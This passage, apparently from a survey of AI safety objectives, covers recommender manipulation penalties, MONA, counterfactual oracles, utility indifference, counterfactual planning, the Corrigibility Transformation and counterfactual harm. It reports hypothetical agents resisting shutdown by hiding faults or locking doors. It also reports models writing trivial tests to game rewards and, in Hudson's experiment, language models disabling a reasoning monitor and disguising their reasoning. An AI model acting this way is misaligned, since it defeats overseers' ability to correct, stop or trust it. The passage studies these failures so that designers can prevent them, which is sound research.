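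Sahbane and colleagues got the best honest behaviour in both games by shielding, which means checking each new policy for deception and keeping the old one if the new one fails. Shielding requires a definition of deception and a safe policy to start from. Their check went through every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

A poorly chosen baseline can defeat the purpose of a path-specific objective even if the causal graph is right. In the example with two kinds of post, varied news scores higher than outrage only if fewer than one user in six would be hooked under the baseline policy. Suppose that a platform has shown outrage for years and its designers use that policy as the baseline. The chance of being hooked is then fixed at 75% whichever post is shown, so varied news scores 35 and outrage scores 70. The recommender has no incentive to hook anyone, but it chooses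 posts as if most users were already hooked, so it shows them outrage, which hooks most of them.

### Penalising the shift itself

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) object in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender with no incentive to manipulate its users can still influence them in systematically undesirable ways, so they measure and penalise that influence.

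Carroll and colleagues use as their reference point how preferences would develop if users had full access to all content and could choose freely. Since nobody can observe such users, they substitute a recommender that selects items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated random recommendations, but they replaced the user's preferences in the reward with the result. Carroll and colleagues keep the real preferences in the reward and add a penalty for departing from the reference.

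Let $x_t$ be the item that the user picks at step $t$, and let $u_t$ be the user's preferences at that time, represented as a list of numbers. Engagement is $u_t^\top x_t$, which is high if the item matches the preferences. Write $u_0$ for the user's initial preferences and $u_t^{rnd}$ for the natural ones. With the equal weights used in the experiments, the recommender maximises the expected total over time of

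$$u_t^\top x_t + u_0^\top x_t + (u_t^{rnd})^\top x_t$$

This equals three times the engagement minus two penalties, one for each set of reference preferences. Each penalty is the amount by which the item suits the user's present preferences better than that reference set. The recommender can still gain by changing preferences, because engagement under the present preferences counts, but it gains less if the items it promotes would not have appealed to the user otherwise.

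Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe what real people prefer. They compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise the reward for the next step, with recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the long-run total. The table shows totals averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
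|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty drove nearly all users towards one set of preferences, and the short-sighted one did the same more weakly. With the penalty, the long-run recommender kept users much closer to both references. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised recommenders predictably did well on the last two measures, since training rewarded them for doing so.

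In practice, the designer has to estimate how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to do this from simulated records of what users had seen and chosen. When tested on the simulated users, a penalised recommender trained against this network scored a total of 15.52 over the three measures, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. The network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, at 7.17, but ranked the two correctly.

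The simulation was designed to reward manipulation, so it provides little evidence of how often real recommenders manipulate people. The penalty also discourages harmless changes. Someone who takes up the violin because of a good recommendation has departed from the natural course as much as someone who becomes addicted to outrage.

### Cutting every path through the future

More recently, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same graphical test to language models. The method trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. This removes every path from the current action through future states to the reward, without using a delicate state or a baseline. The paper proves that the agent then has no control incentive on any later state or reward.

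In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as judged by tests it had not written. However, multi-step cheating could return if the overseer's approval depended on an action's actual outcome.

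An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer within a single step, such as by making a bad action look promising. It may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams for a different problem, getting an AI system to report what it knows.

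## Acting as if in a different world

A path-specific objective scores an agent's actions without counting the agent's influence on one part of the world. Some designs go further and have the agent work out which action would be best in a world that differs from the real one, such as a world in which its off switch does nothing, and then take that action in the real world.

### An answer that nobody reads

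An AI oracle is a system that only answers questions, but it can still affect the world because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and it gets the highest possible reward for escaping. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. If its operators always switched it off before reading the answer, it would gain nothing by trying to escape, but it would also have no incentive to answer correctly.

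Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

1. The oracle gives an answer $o$ to a question about a measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next year.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event $E$ occurs. The answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and gives the oracle a score $S(F,o)$.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and only then read the answer.

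The reward is therefore $R = I_E\, S(F,o)$, where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The score $S$ has to be a proper scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, under which the oracle does best by answering with the expected value of $F$. The best answer is then $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer.

In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit after a forecast is published equals 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would earn 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The table compares an oracle scored on published forecasts with a counterfactual oracle whose answers are erased 1% of the time.

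| Forecast | Profit after publication | Reward of the ordinary oracle | Expected reward of the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | −1.17 | −0.03 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | −0.20 |

The ordinary oracle does best with a forecast of 10.5, which comes true only because people read it, while the counterfactual oracle does best with 6. A smaller chance of erasure would shrink all the counterfactual oracle's expected rewards in the same proportion and leave its best answer unchanged. It also gains nothing by persuading readers to release it, because its reward is already fixed at 0 when they read the answer. This assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic system.

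Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because companies earned 30% more than forecast when people had read the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, so erasing fewer of them gives people more forecasts to read but slows the training.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this oracle with a twin network, a diagram that shows an actual and a counterfactual world side by side. No arrow leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

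#### What to ask it

A counterfactual oracle can answer questions that an automatic system can score after the oracle's answer is erased. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work, but only if somebody tests the treatment even when the prediction has been erased.

The oracle can also pick the most likely of several outcomes. Suppose it names an election candidate and a probability $o$. After an erasure, it receives a reward of $2o - o^2$ if that candidate wins and $-o^2$ otherwise. If the candidate's true chance of winning is $p$, the best choice is $o = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. The oracle therefore names the candidate with the highest chance.

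An oracle that answers as if nobody will read its answer cannot predict what will happen once people have read it. This limitation doesn't make its warnings less useful. For example, if it forecasts how many people a flood would kill if nobody knew the flood was coming, people who read the forecast can leave.

One objection is that the world after an erasure may be unusual. Suppose a hospital plans its staffing around the oracle's forecasts of how many patients it will treat. After an erasure it has no plan and may have to turn patients away. If so, the oracle will forecast a low number every week, even though the hospital could treat more patients whenever it receives a forecast. The more people rely on the oracle, the less the world after an erasure resembles their own. Armstrong's wire had the same problem, because people might react strangely if the signal failed to switch the agent on.

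Armstrong and O'Rourke specifically rule out responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If investors did this and read a forecast of 6, the company would earn 7.8. The first oracle would predict this and answer about 7.8, so its answer would again depend on how people respond to a forecast.

### Compensating an agent for shutdown

The counterfactual oracle acts as if nobody will ever read its answer, even if it knows that somebody almost certainly will. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this effective disbelief and illustrate it with a coin toss. Someone who is certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that receives the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads will do the same, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

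Utility indifference uses a similar idea to stop an agent from interfering with its off switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent should shut down if the button is pressed, but should neither prevent nor cause a press. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Within these limits, it should pursue its task. Nayebi (2026) restates these requirements and intends his ranked utilities to satisfy them.

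The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down when its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose a robot's task is worth 10 and there is a 40% chance that the button will be pressed. The robot can hide a fault, which lowers the chance to 10%, or stage an accident, which raises it to 90%. Either action reduces the value of its task by 1.

| Reward for shutting down | Behave normally | Hide the fault | Stage an accident |
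|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the reward is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to cause one. In this example, the robot behaves normally if the reward is between 7 and 10.2. The less the robot loses by preventing or causing a press, the closer the reward must be to 10, the amount it could have earned without a press.

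That amount varies from one situation to another, so the designer has to calculate the compensation. Let $U_N$ be the utility for the normal task and $U_S$ the utility for shutting down. After a press, the agent receives $U_S + \theta$, where

$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid a]$$

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* gives this formula but adds that researchers now consider it flawed, because of an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. The entry treats the minus sign in front of $U_S$ as a warning. For instance, an agent would receive too much compensation if it could make shutdown look worse during the calculation than it really is.

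#### A loose wire and a strange bet

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should also want to keep the button working. Compensation alone doesn't achieve this. Suppose the wire to the button has come loose and mending it would lower the robot's utility by 0.1. The robot expects a utility of 10 whether or not the button works, so it leaves the wire alone. If it could use the copper for its task, it would take the wire.

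The agent also behaves as if it believed nobody would press the button. Suppose someone offers it a bet in which it gains 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does. The agent accepts even if a press is almost certain, because the compensation covers the loss.

The robot's incentives depend on what it means to suppose that nobody presses the button. Suppose a factory robot's task is worth 10 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. If the designer conditions on no press, the task is worth 5 on average. But the robot can raise this to 10 by arranging for someone to press the button in every bad year, because a year without a press is then always a good one. This incentive disappears if the designer instead imagines intervening to prevent a press, because half of the years remain bad.

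#### Wristbands at a concert

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a different way of making an agent indifferent. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. It later gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 for serving anyone without one. To check age, it can judge by appearance, which is right two-thirds of the time, or ask for identification, which loses it 1. Staff check only 1% of its decisions, and the robot loses 1 if they find a mistake. It therefore gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks.

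The remedy is to base the later reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot's own decision about the wristband no longer affects that reward. Serving someone who looks too young now earns 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so the robot refuses.

However, the robot now responds to its estimate of the customer's age, not to the wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider the method unsuitable when people want to use the event to control the agent. The effect of an off switch built this way would depend on whether people would have pressed it under some default policy, so actually pressing it might do nothing.

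### Planning with a dead button

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) obtains indifference by changing the model in which the agent plans, so no compensation is needed. Holtman distinguishes the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers observations, from the planning world, a model the agent builds from what it has learned. The designer deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate in some respect. At each step, the agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the learning world.

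Holtman's stop-button agent has two modes, "go" and "stop". In the learning world, pressing the button switches the agent to "stop", and it then does nothing. The planning world has no modes, so the agent carries on even if someone presses the button.

Suppose such an agent makes 10 paperclips per step and plans 10 steps ahead. Someone is walking towards the button and will press it after the first step. The agent could spend that step locking the door.

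1. The agent builds a planning world that starts from the current situation. In it, the person reaches the button and presses it, but nothing happens to the agent.
2. If the agent makes paperclips throughout, it gets 100 in the planning world. If it locks the door first, it gets 90.
3. It therefore makes 10 paperclips in the real world.
4. The person presses the real button. The agent switches to "stop" and makes no more paperclips, whatever the planning world recommends.

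An agent with an accurate planning world would expect 10 paperclips from leaving the door open and 90 from locking it, so it would lock the door.

The same method works for an agent whose operators can replace its reward function through an input terminal. In Holtman's example, the agent can make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a reward function that gives it $10^{10000}$ per step. If it plans with an accurate model of the world, it installs the new function. In the edited planning world, the reward function stays as it is now, so using the terminal only wastes a step. Holtman had earlier used a compensating term to define an agent with exactly the same behaviour, but he considers the planning version easier to understand.

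Holtman also uses the method to build an oracle. In its planning world, people always see a blank screen, so no real answer has to be erased. But the learning system has to predict how people react to a blank screen without having observed it. Holtman suggests using past cases in which people received answers to unrelated questions, since those answers gave them no more information about the current question than a blank screen would.

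#### What Holtman leaves unprotected

The edit removes only the agent's direct reason to protect itself from the button. Holtman describes an agent that considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips. The people in its planning world behave like real people, so they may give in more readily if they cannot reach the button. This gives the agent an indirect reason to block access to the button, even though pressing it has no effect on the agent in the planning world. The reason disappears if the agent's overseers would always get to the button first.

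Holtman adds an automatic stop that triggers when the agent expects more reward than a set limit, because such a high expectation may mean that the agent has become too powerful. The stop may catch a plan for coercion that is very likely to succeed, but it does not catch every dangerous plan.

The agent may also damage its controls for reasons unrelated to what they do. For example, an input terminal contains metal that the agent could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap metal near the factory. The agent might also tamper with the computer that runs it, for example by writing a high paperclip count directly into its memory. Holtman proposes capping the total reward, placing sensors around the computer and setting a penalty of 200 times the cap for triggering them. Even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the sensors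 then has an expected penalty of twice the maximum reward.

Random exploratory actions or errors in the learned model could still damage the button. Stopping the agent also does not stop other agents it has built, which Holtman calls an unsolved problem. He concludes that no single mechanism can reduce the risk to zero and that a powerful agent needs several.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

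*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a four-step method for turning a given goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist updates. A goal here consists of a reward function and a discount factor, and an update replaces the goal or shuts the agent down.

1. Add a choice to every action $a$, so that the agent can take it while refusing any update ($a_0$) or while accepting it ($a_1$). Refusing costs nothing.
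2. Estimate $Q_G(s, a_0)$, the long-run value under the original goal $G$ of taking the action in state $s$, refusing updates and continuing to pursue $G$.
3. Reward the agent with this value whether it refuses or accepts, and add a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts.
4. Set the discount factor to 0, so that only this immediate reward matters, and pay it after the agent has chosen the action but before the action takes effect.

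With $i = 1$ for accepting and $i = 0$ for refusing, the new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\, \mathbb{I}(i = 1)$$

where $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that an agent earns 32 for reaching a target and that its discount factor is 0.95. The direct route takes 5 steps but crosses a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. A detour of 9 steps passes a button that disables the signal. With a bonus of 8, the values are:

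| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Direct route, accept | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 20.2 | 28.2 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If it could not refuse, it would make the detour. Because it can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to make the detour, and the new reward then makes accepting the shutdown signal better than refusing it, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts the signal.

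#### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if the goal were certain to survive any update sent through designated channels. The first of the main theorem's two parts is that the transformation turns any "basic" goal into a corrigible one. A basic goal places no intrinsic value on the agent having a particular goal, so a goal that rewards the agent for remaining a paperclip maker is not basic.

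The second part is that at least one optimal policy for the transformed goal serves the original goal as well as the original optimal policy does, up to the first update signal. This requires each action to affect the environment in the same way whichever goal the agent has. That condition would fail if people cooperated more readily with a corrigible agent, but Hudson expects this to favour the transformed goal.

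The transformation does not discourage an agent from preventing updates if the agent loses nothing by doing so. If the button lay on the direct route, the agent would have no reason to avoid pressing it. Hudson therefore says that disrupting the update system must always make the agent lose something. An extension covers other agents that the agent creates, but it assumes that the designer can list the actions that create agents without this property.

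The value in step 2 is also hard to learn, because a trained agent hardly ever refuses an update. Hudson suggests sometimes treating an "accept" action as a refusal during training, and doing so more often as training goes on.

#### Shutdown tiles, fruit and a monitor

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles that could shut it down, only one of which was a designated channel. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs in two versions of the world, which is about as often as possible, since the tile sent a signal 90% of the time. Four other kinds of agent, including two with an extra reward for shutting down, accepted it in less than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse usually disabled the tile.

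In the second experiment, an agent collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that taught it to avoid unripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted 95–98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was. An agent with a large reward for being updated accepted 96% where fruit was plentiful but 74% where it was scarce. An agent that could not refuse updates avoided supervised unripe fruit, picking an average of 0.33 where fruit was plentiful, compared with 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits.

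The third experiment tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating. Hudson told them to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73% of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, they switched it off in 1% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

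This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The models may simply have followed the second half of that instruction. Hudson did not test a prompt that only forbade disabling the monitor and did not train any language model on a transformed goal.

### When somebody does press the button

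In each of these designs, the agent chooses its actions for a world that will probably turn out to differ from the real one. The designs vary in what the agent does if that happens.

| Design | Imagined world | What happens in reality | What the agent does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Nobody reads the answer | People read it | Nothing, because it is already off |
| Utility indifference | Nobody presses the button | Somebody presses it | Pursues the shutdown utility |
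| Counterfactual planning | The button has no effect on the agent | Somebody presses it | Does nothing from then on |
| Corrigibility Transformation | The agent refuses updates | An update arrives | Accepts it and adopts the new goal |

The difference between the imagined world and the real one only makes the oracle's answer less accurate, because the oracle has no further actions to take. The other three agents may be in the middle of a job. For example, a robot might be able to repair a boiler, with a 50% chance that somebody will shut it down halfway through. The repair is worth 10 if the robot finishes and −20 if it leaves the boiler in pieces, so it is worth −5 on average. Under all three designs, the robot values the repair at 10 and starts it, because in the imagined world it always finishes. It has no reason to prevent the shutdown, but also no reason to prepare for it. An agent that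 took the shutdown into account would decline the job or try to prevent the shutdown.

The imagined world can also be wrong in other ways. Holtman's agent rebuilds its planning world from the real situation at every step, so it can correct for ordinary surprises, but it cannot correct the designer's edit. In simulations of an agent with an input terminal, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal did not work. An agent that expects this may prepare for an attack in the real world, where the terminal works and people have no reason to attack.

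Hudson's agent may resist a shutdown that comes through any channel other than the designated one. In the first experiment, the agent was meant to disable the undesignated tile and accept a signal from the designated one. If the designated channel failed and people cut the power instead, the transformed goal would give the agent no reason to let them.

Holtman suggests that his agent could follow a prepared shutdown policy instead of doing nothing, which might let it put the boiler back together before it stops. But somebody would have to work out beforehand how to stop safely at any point in any job, and Soares and colleagues consider safe shutdown difficult to define in its own right.

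## Harm as a loss compared with a default

An impact penalty covers changes to the world in general, while harm is narrower because it always happens to somebody. The counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, compares a person's situation with a baseline. An action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a quantity an agent can compute from a structural causal model and use in its decisions.

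### Two treatments, 80 survivors each

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of those who would otherwise have died and has no effect on anybody else. Treatment 2 cures everyone except the 20% of patients who are allergic to it, and it kills them. The allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered anyway and patients who would have died. The outcomes for 100 patients are:

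| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who would recover untreated | 50 live | 50 live | 40 live, 10 die |
| 50 who would die untreated | 50 die | 30 live, 20 die | 40 live, 10 die |
| Total alive | 50 | 80 | 80 |

An agent that looks only at survival rates cannot choose between the treatments. But treatment 2 kills 10 people who would have lived without it, and treatment 1 kills nobody.

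Let $a$ be the agent's action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the utility of the person affected. Let $\bar a$ be a default action and $Y_{\bar a}$ the outcome it would have produced. The harm done by the action is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

The benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Both are backward-looking, since the probability takes account of what actually happened.

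Suppose that living has utility 1 and dying has utility 0, and that the default is no treatment. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had an allergy, which doesn't change the 1/2 probability that they would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die after treatment 2, its expected harm before anyone takes it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died untreated too, so the harm is 0.

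Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here this is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of harm in exchange for slightly more benefit. To make it harm-averse, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

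so that harm counts $1+\lambda$ times as much as benefit. Treatment 1 still scores 0.8, while treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$. If treatment 2 were the only one available, an agent with $\lambda$ above 3 would leave everybody untreated, although 30 more patients in every 100 would then die.

Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of the question being asked about harm, so it need not be "do nothing". The answer depends on the default, much as the result of a trial depends on what the control group receives. Suppose an untreated patient dies. If a passer-by failed to treat the patient, the natural default is no treatment, and the passer-by did no harm. If a doctor failed to give treatment 1 when clinical guidelines required it, the default is treatment 1. With treatment 1, the patient would have survived with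 probability 0.6, so the harm is 0.6.

Unlike most impact penalties, this measure requires the utility function of the person affected. It also assigns no harm to changes that leave everyone as well off as before.

### An assistant that gambles with the money

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested \$80 and can expect a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add \$10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the \$80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

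An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost \$100, she now loses \$2,000. A risk-averse assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. If the multiple is small, the assistant enlarges the investment, and if it is large, the assistant cancels it. It never makes the clever trade, because that trade leaves Alice exposed to the market and the assistant treats market losses as if it had caused them.

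A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if $\lambda$ is above about 12, because the trade can never leave Alice worse off than the default. Below that value, it multiplies her investment by 20, as the first assistant does, because this gamble adds \$1,900 to the expected return and its expected harm is only about \$158. A moderate penalty on harm therefore does not prevent extreme gambles.

### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

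Richens and colleagues prove that designers cannot, in general, avoid counterfactuals by giving a lower reward for deaths after treatment 2. They call an objective factual if it is the average of some function of the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Ordinary reward functions are of this kind. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

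Their theorem applies to a choice between a default and two or more other actions, none of which has a worst outcome better than another's best outcome. For every factual objective, there is then some change in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising the objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained after the change.

If the two treatments swapped roles, so that treatment 1 killed allergic patients and treatment 2 harmed nobody, trials would give the same results, with 80% of patients surviving on either treatment and 50% surviving without one. A factual objective depends only on these results, so it ranks the treatments the same way before and after the swap. If it ranks treatment 1 higher, it is wrong after the swap, and if it ranks treatment 2 higher, it is wrong before the swap. If it ranks them equally, it permits the harmful choice in both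 cases.

The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. Because the trials cannot distinguish the two worlds, an agent that has learned only from them cannot calculate the harm. The harm-averse agent chooses correctly because somebody has given it the right causal model.

#### A slightly lower dose

Richens and colleagues applied their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a model of how symptoms respond to the dose, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero.

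The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A dose low enough to reduce the expected harm by 90% lowers the average improvement by only 2%, because near the best dose the benefit hardly changes while the harm rises steeply.

However, the expected harm was already tiny at 19.3 mg. With the paper's parameters, it is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. The utility also leaves out side effects, which are a common reason to prescribe less of a drug. The study shows how to do the calculation, but it is not evidence that doctors should change the dose.

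### Golf clubs, thieves and a broken arm

Philosophers have found many cases in which the counterfactual comparative account seems to give the wrong answer. Ben Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is so jumbled that philosophers should replace it with more coherent concepts. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue that a formal theory of causation can make the concept usable, but they define harm differently from Richens and colleagues.

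They rely on actual causation, which is a relation between particular events, such as one robbery and one loss. To test whether an action caused an outcome, one imagines a different action while holding some other facts as they really were. If the outcome changes for some choice of facts to hold, the action was a cause. In place of a default action, Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, meaning how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

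1. The person's actual utility is below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left the person even worse off.

Richens and colleagues can also hold facts fixed, by counting only chosen causal paths, as a path-specific objective does. They call the result direct harm if it leaves out effects that pass through other events, such as another person's reaction, and total harm if it includes everything. Six cases from the two papers show how the definitions differ:

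- Gift: Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them.
- Two thieves: A thief steals Bob's golf clubs. Another thief would have stolen them a moment later.
- Fence: A self-driving car finds a stationary car in its way and steers into a safety fence, which injures the driver slightly. Hitting the other car would have injured him badly.
- River: Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and saves her from drowning but breaks her arm.
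- Soldier: An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed him.
- Refund: A thief steals money from Bob, and a kind colleague gives him the same amount.

The table applies each definition with the most natural defaults. In the fence case, being uninjured is worth 1, a slight injury 0.5 and a bad injury 0. In the other cases with numbers, having the clubs is worth 1 and money is worth its amount.

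| Case | Total harm | Direct harm | Default-utility definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0 | 0 | no harm |
| Two thieves | 0 | 1 | harm |
| Fence | 0 | 0.5 | harm, but not strict |
| River | 0 | 0 | harm only if a safe rescue was possible and is the default |
| Soldier | 0 | 0 | harm |
| Refund | 0 | the amount stolen | no harm |

Under both definitions, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the clubs, because Robin has no claim to them. If Robin had paid for them in a shop, the default would be that he receives them, and a shop assistant who kept them would harm him. Beckers and colleagues add an example in which the causal structure stays the same and only the default differs. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe.

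Bob would have lost his clubs whichever thief arrived first, so the total harm of the theft is zero. Both papers solve this problem, called pre-emption, by holding fixed the fact that the other thief stole nothing, so without the theft Bob would still have his clubs.

Rescuing Betty injures her arm. The injury would count as harm if the baseline were only the state of her arm when she fell in. Compared with no rescue, the total harm is zero and the benefit is large. Compared with a rescue that spared her arm, there is some harm. Beckers and colleagues let the modeller decide whether such a rescue was possible, and whether someone in Betty's position could expect to come out uninjured.

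The driver in the fence case may also object that the car did not alert him. Its makers had assumed that drivers need 10 seconds to react, and the crash was 8 seconds away. If he could in fact have steered round the obstacle, alerting him counts as one of the alternatives, and Beckers and colleagues' definition classes the harm as strict. They intend the definition to identify this disagreement, not to settle it.

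#### Where the two definitions part

Richens and colleagues use the soldier example to argue that their rivals' definition counts some harmless decisions as harmful. The soldier would have died whatever the officer decided. But if one holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the decision counts as a cause of death. They use the refund example to argue that the definition also misses some harms. Bob ends up with as much money as he started with, so his utility is not below the default, and the definition counts the theft as harmless.

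The rival definition can also fail to distinguish the two treatments if every available option counts as an alternative. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 1, 16 are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived with it. Of the 20 who die after treatment 2, 16 would have survived with treatment 1. If survival is the default, each treatment therefore harms 16 patients. A modeller can restore the difference by making "no treatment" the only alternative, but that is in effect a default action.

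Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can never do harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. Suppose that a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. The doctor has accidentally harmed the patient, but the definition gives a harm of zero if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that someone who wants to know what the drug did should compare giving it with giving no drug.

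Beckers and colleagues also object that the definition does not determine which causal paths to count. This objection is hard to answer. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who takes \$1 from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from taking \$2, and someone who shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the thief and total harm for the shooter to match the verdicts most people would give, that the thief did harm and the shooter did not. A person can choose between the measures after reading the story, but an agent would need a rule, and neither paper provides one. The default utility leaves a similar gap.

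### What a trial cannot count

To calculate the harm of treatment 2, an agent has to know how many patients would die with it and live without it. No trial can measure this number, as with Bareinboim and colleagues' imaginary drug. The figure of 10 in 100 depends on assuming that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered and patients who would not.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn have argued that medical decisions do not need counterfactual figures. A doctor with a new patient has to choose between predicted outcomes, which trials can supply. If the patient has an 80% chance of surviving with either treatment, that chance does not depend on which other patients would have survived untreated. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud have made a related case against using counterfactual harm in medicine.

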